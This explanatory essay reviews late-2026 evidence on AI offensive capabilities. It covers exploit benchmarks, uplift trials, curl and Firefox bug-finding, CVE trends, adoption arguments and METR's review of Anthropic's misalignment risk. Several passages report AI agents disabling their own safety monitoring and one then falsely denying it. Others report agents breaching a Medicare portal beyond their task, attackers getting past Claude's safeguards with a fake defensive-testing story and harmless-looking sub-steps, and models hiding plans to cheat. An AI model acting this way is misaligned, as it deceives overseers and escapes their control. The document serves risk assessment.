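| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

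GLM-5.1 came much closer to GPT-5.5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, it found 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt, and over 80% as many with detailed instructions. In ExploitGym, it built one exploit for every 30 that GPT-5.5 built, and none of its exploits worked against ordinary defences.

More time didn't close the gap between the models. When the researchers allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 got nearly all its successes in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones after two hours. Separate attempts might have helped more, since each model had only one per task. Some of the low scores had causes other than lack of skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit, and GLM-5.1 refused 23 tasks on safety grounds. Some flaws may have been impossible to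 exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

An attacker wouldn't care whether an exploit used the intended flaw. Counting every retrieved secret raises the total to 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5, which nearly closes the gap between them. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 remain far behind, with 65 and 36. In some of the cases where the agent used a different flaw, it had decided that the given one was useless and searched the program for another.

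A second test, ExploitBench, has a more detailed scale. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it from 41 flaws in V8. It measures 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes, and automatic checks decide whether a model has shown each one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. In these runs, the harness reminded models to keep working or to finish in time. Without the reminders, Mythos Preview still averaged 9.55, while GPT-5.5 fell to 4.30.

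All the models could trigger the flaws, so a test that measured only triggering would have missed most of the difference between them. This had already happened with CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits.

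Models weaker than the best one could also do serious damage to less protected targets. Cheng and colleagues simulated thefts from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Real attackers had exploited these contracts in 2026, after the models' training data ended. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview could have stolen $35 million and the next-best model about $20 million, a much smaller gap than on V8.

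Models with stronger reasoning can also find attacks on the mathematics behind a system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the attacker's work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Small models have repeatedly spotted ordinary software flaws, but no experiment has shown one making a discovery of this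 kind.

### Models released since the spring

Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. For browser exploits, this took about three months. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an August 2026 model with downloadable weights, nearly matched Mythos Preview's success rate at building complete exploits in a test on browser engines. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, had failed every V8 task in ExploitGym.

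This result comes from one benchmark, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM 5.3 the most capable model with downloadable weights to date. But the result shows how quickly a skill can spread from a restricted model to one that anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. Across twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about eight months.

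Models have also become better at rejecting false alarms. In October 2026, a published harness used DeepSeek V4 Pro, another downloadable model, to examine a working program, and 94.5% of its reports were correct. In the April tests, an older DeepSeek model had reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code every time. The two tests differ too much to show how large the improvement is, but they suggest that the false alarms in April didn't reflect a permanent limit of such models.

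### What mediocre systems can do

A mediocre system can spot many flaws once it is pointed to the right code. It can help a little with choosing where to look, though ordinary search programs do most of that work. It is unreliable at rejecting false alarms by itself, but a crash detector can do this for memory errors. It can't build exploits for well-defended software, such as browsers and operating-system kernels. For that kind of software, it can help defenders more than attackers, because a developer can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

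Attackers can get around the limit by dividing the work. Cheap models can search widely for flaws, and a stronger model or a skilled person can build the exploit. Attackers can also choose easier targets. Bugcrowd, the security company that helped build ExploitBench, thinks public models can probably already complete exploits on less hardened software, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

Some flaws hardly need an exploit. For example, if a website doesn't check whether a record belongs to the person requesting it, anyone who notices can read other people's records. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports a test on flaws of this kind in which a downloadable model, at a cost of $4.29 per run, did better than Mythos Preview at finding the known flaws and avoiding false alarms. The comparison is uneven because Mythos Preview was searching for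 many other kinds of flaw at the same time and Semgrep scored it by a different method. But the result fits those of HoF-Bench, where cheap models did best on web software. The argument that mediocre systems can find dangerous exploits is therefore strongest for ordinary websites and the personal data they hold, and weakest for the heavily defended systems in the April announcement.

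## Trials with people and records of real use

In the experiments on software flaws, researchers chose the targets and checked the results. Outside the laboratory, a model's effect depends on who uses it, what they ask, and whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Trials measure this effect by randomly assigning people or tasks to a group with a model or a group without one. Records of attacks and repairs show what happens when nobody controls the conditions.

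### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

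The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The sample was small, and these developers knew their projects so well that a model had little to add. Results differed under other conditions. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features shortened it by about 21%, though with a wide interval. The more lasting lesson of METR's trial is that developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, a gap of 39 percentage points. This is a reason for caution about surveys, including METR's own. METR (2026) reported in May that the median survey participant estimated a threefold gain in speed from AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier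 gap, gave lower estimates of the change in the value of their work than any other group.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR calls the data unreliable.

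The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for 40 of them and make no difference to the rest, the true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40, the trial measures only 7%. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than its estimate, but can't tell by how much.

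Neither trial is much evidence about attackers, because maintainers of a mature project have to meet its standards for tests, style and documentation, while an exploit only has to work. The models are also old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was a small fraction of what METR measured for leading models a year later.

### Novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran a larger trial on a more dangerous subject. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,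 with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times as high.

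Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make the work easy for novices, but it could easily have missed a real benefit.

The smaller outcomes suggest that the models made some difference. In the simplest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual statistical threshold. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how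 few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

The same generation of models looked far more capable on a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, scored 43.8%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could search the internet and answered only questions from their own specialities.

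Studies of novices often use written questions too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much models helped novices on eight benchmarks, including the virology test, all of which participants could complete at a computer. Such a study can show whether models improve novices' answers, but not whether novices could act on them.

Several things in Active Site's records could explain the difference. Experts write the benchmark questions and know which terms to use, while a beginner may not notice that an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact analysis of genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how to do something with one's hands. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, although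 people who used the models more did no better.

I would not apply this result to today's models or to more experienced users. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which are about a year and a half older than the leading models of December 2026. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models probably make fewer of the analytical errors that held participants back. A trained biologist, like the one in Transformer's scenario of a narrow system used by an expert, would also catch more of the remaining errors. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case.

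### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

Software gives a more direct record, because maintainers learn how useful an AI's reports are when they try to fix the problems it describes. Two projects in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of restricted access to Mythos Preview, had opposite experiences in spring 2026.

The first was curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the report that curl's maintainers received in May, after someone with access to the model ran the scan for them. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was primarily marketing.

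Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the opposite experience. Its engineers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 they fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of these for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity.

Differences between the two projects explain much of the contrast. Firefox is far larger than curl and has to run code from any website its users visit. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so the easier flaws were gone. In curl's scan, copies of the model read the code and then reread it to check their findings. Mozilla's harness instead made the model build and run a test case for each suspected bug, which removed most of the false alarms. The curl result is therefore fair evidence that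 Mythos Preview added little to a small, well-searched program, but weak evidence about most other software.

Mozilla rates a Firefox bug as high-severity when a test causes a certain kind of crash, and doesn't usually check whether anyone could exploit it. Such a bug isn't a working attack by itself, because an attacker would normally have to combine several to get through the browser's layers of protection. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried an escape route that an earlier design change had closed.

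Later events at curl partly weakened and partly supported Stenberg's verdict. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner for open-source code reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. It could let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine, although Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult. The May report had found no memory errors of this kind, though the code may have changed in the meantime. Then, in November, the scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

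AI has made curl's code safer, but it has also made its maintainers' work harder. The project has confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, from all sources. Up to May, it had published 188 in its whole history. Each one takes people's time, and so does each false report. Since 26 October, the project has asked researchers to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, because its maintainers can no longer cope with handling them privately. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use them.

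### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

The same surge appears in the public catalogue of software flaws, where each entry is called a CVE. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams expected about 66,000 entries for 2026. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than twice the total for 2025.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives the most detailed figures. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck first found evidence of attacks on 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same period. Reports in November put the share at about the same level. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, or 1.3%, so flaws found with AI were no more likely than others to be exploited.

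The number of exploited flaws that defenders have to deal with can grow even when the percentage exploited stays the same. If the total number of flaws rises from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number exploited doubles from 700 to 1,400.

Exploitation hasn't doubled. The share of published flaws that are exploited was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen since, because publication has outpaced attacks. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Google found a faster increase when it counted only flaws disclosed and exploited within the same period. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 of these from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. Exploitation rose by both counts, but more slowly than the number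 of published flaws.

It is too early to treat the low share as settled, because attacks often come long after a flaw is published. For flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. At August's rate of publication, about 28,000 of the year's flaws were less than 80 days old in mid-November. The 1.4% also compares attacks first seen in a period, including attacks on flaws from earlier years, with flaws published in that period, so it does not measure the share of this year's flaws that attackers will eventually use.

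Google thinks attackers may be using AI more to study public patches than to discover flaws. A patch shows where the flaw was, and a model can help attackers exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and attackers built on that research. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within the week.

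### What the counts leave out

The number of catalogued flaws depends on who records them and how they are counted. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that part of the year's growth came from organisations that expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws. Counting rules can also lower the total, as when Mozilla grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 into three entries, one of which covers 154 bugs. Programs that people generate with AI for a single use may contain flaws that are never catalogued.

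Exploitation figures have a different bias, because they include only attacks that someone noticed, investigated and reported. Investigators can often identify the flaw an attacker used without being able to tell whether a model helped find it. So the low number of known attacks on AI-found flaws is some evidence that AI hasn't yet caused a wave of exploitation, but it doesn't measure how much attackers use AI.

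### Flaws that wait for repair

Discovering a software flaw helps defenders only when they repair it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software, and VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity has followed it closely. The September figures below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and most of the November figures come from his *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

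| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings claimed by Anthropic | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

Finding security flaws is getting much easier, but fixing them still depends on people. In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. About 4% of the valid flaws it had reported to maintainers by November were marked fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that as of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

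The ledger makes the programme look less useful than it is. It omits flaws that partner companies find and repair in their own software, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one release already outnumber the 217 in the ledger. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws they knew about, and that a patch took two weeks on average. That rate, about 14%, is slow but well above 4%. The later bulk reports probably contain many minor flaws that maintainers have good reason to leave until last.

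The backlog still matters for risk, because others can find the same flaws with similar models. Stenberg assumes that someone else would have reported the 45 flaws in curl if Anthropic hadn't. Large organisations with their own engineers, such as Mozilla, can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but volunteers who maintain a small library may only get a longer list of unfixed flaws.

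### Attacks and accidents on the record

The best-known account of a cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI is Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It describes a group, which Anthropic judged to be backed by the Chinese state, that used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and split the attack into steps that looked harmless by themselves. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions.

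The attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so the operation didn't depend on new kinds of exploit. Claude saved them labour, as in Carlini's argument about cost, but it also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The case is strong evidence that attackers will hand much of an operation to a model. Claude was among the best models of its time, so the case isn't evidence about mediocre systems. The percentage rests on Anthropic's account alone.

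OpenAI has published cases in which nobody intended an attack. By 16 October 2026, it had disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

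Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents are the best available evidence that agents sometimes do damage without a malicious user. They don't show how often, because 19 cases could come from thousands of agent runs or from billions. The number also depends on what companies notice and choose to publish, so a developer that monitors its agents carefully and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Records of misuse are even less complete. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign because the attackers used a model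 on its servers. If they had run a downloadable model on their own machines, no AI company would have had a record of it. Because of delays like the three months in the Medicare case, an autumn with few reported incidents may not have been safe.

### The case that adoption limits harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest why impressive abilities produce such modest effects. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. A new method first has to become a useful product, then people have to adopt it, and finally organisations have to change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because the gains came only when owners rearranged the whole factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too.

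Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to danger, arguing that an ability becomes harmful only when someone gives the system power to act. Institutions are slowest to do so where mistakes would be most serious. A hospital or a power company will want a record of reliable work first, and law or insurance may require one. Failures should therefore appear in less important jobs before the system gets an important one. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in safeguards inside the model, because it has no information about whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud. They would rather strengthen the defences that an attack has to pass, such as email filters and secure browsers.

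The evidence from trials and attacks supports a good part of this. Novices with excellent written advice mostly failed in the lab. The number of newly exploited software flaws grew much more slowly than the number of newly published ones, and Firefox's existing defences blocked a line of attack that the model kept trying.

The argument is weakest where the user isn't an institution. A criminal group has no regulator, insurer or duty to the people it harms, and it can start using a model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that attackers still have to get past the defences, but those defences belong to organisations that change slowly. The delay that keeps a hospital from handing its decisions to an AI also holds up its security updates, and attackers in the BeyondTrust case needed only four days.

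Another reply is that organisations don't always wait for a record of reliability. OpenAI's agents had enough access to reach a government portal and interfere with their own monitoring before the company understood why they would do such things. AI companies also face fewer barriers to adopting their own models than a hospital does. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in the company's research. If better models mainly speed up the development of better models, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives less protection.

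No recorded incident comes close to a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account explains this better than the idea that great ability leads quickly to great harm. Their account is a good reason to expect delay in most fields, but a much weaker one for attacks on software, where attackers adopt the technology faster than defenders.

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means a tendency to pursue aims the developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and training for good behaviour. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out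 misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

One can see how much depends on ability by splitting the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries, if able}) \times P(\text{not stopped, if it tries})$$

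Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe. The risk then can't exceed 1%, even if the model would certainly try and nobody would stop it. Evaluators can conclude this while knowing almost nothing about the model's tendencies or the quality of the monitoring. If the chance that a later model is able rises to 60%, the chance that it would try and not be stopped has to be below about 1.7% to keep the risk under 1%. Evaluators would need strong evidence about the model's tendencies and the monitoring to show that, and METR found this part of the evidence inadequate.

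One advantage of resting the case on ability is that ability is easier to test than intentions. A model that can't complete a long task under good conditions probably can't do it in secret either. But ability also changes faster than the other factors, and better reasoning may make those factors harder to measure. A model that plans well may be better at recognising a test or avoiding a monitor, and some models have already learned to hide their plans to cheat.

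METR's judgement therefore applies to the models it considered and may not hold for their successors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, less than three weeks after the review came out.
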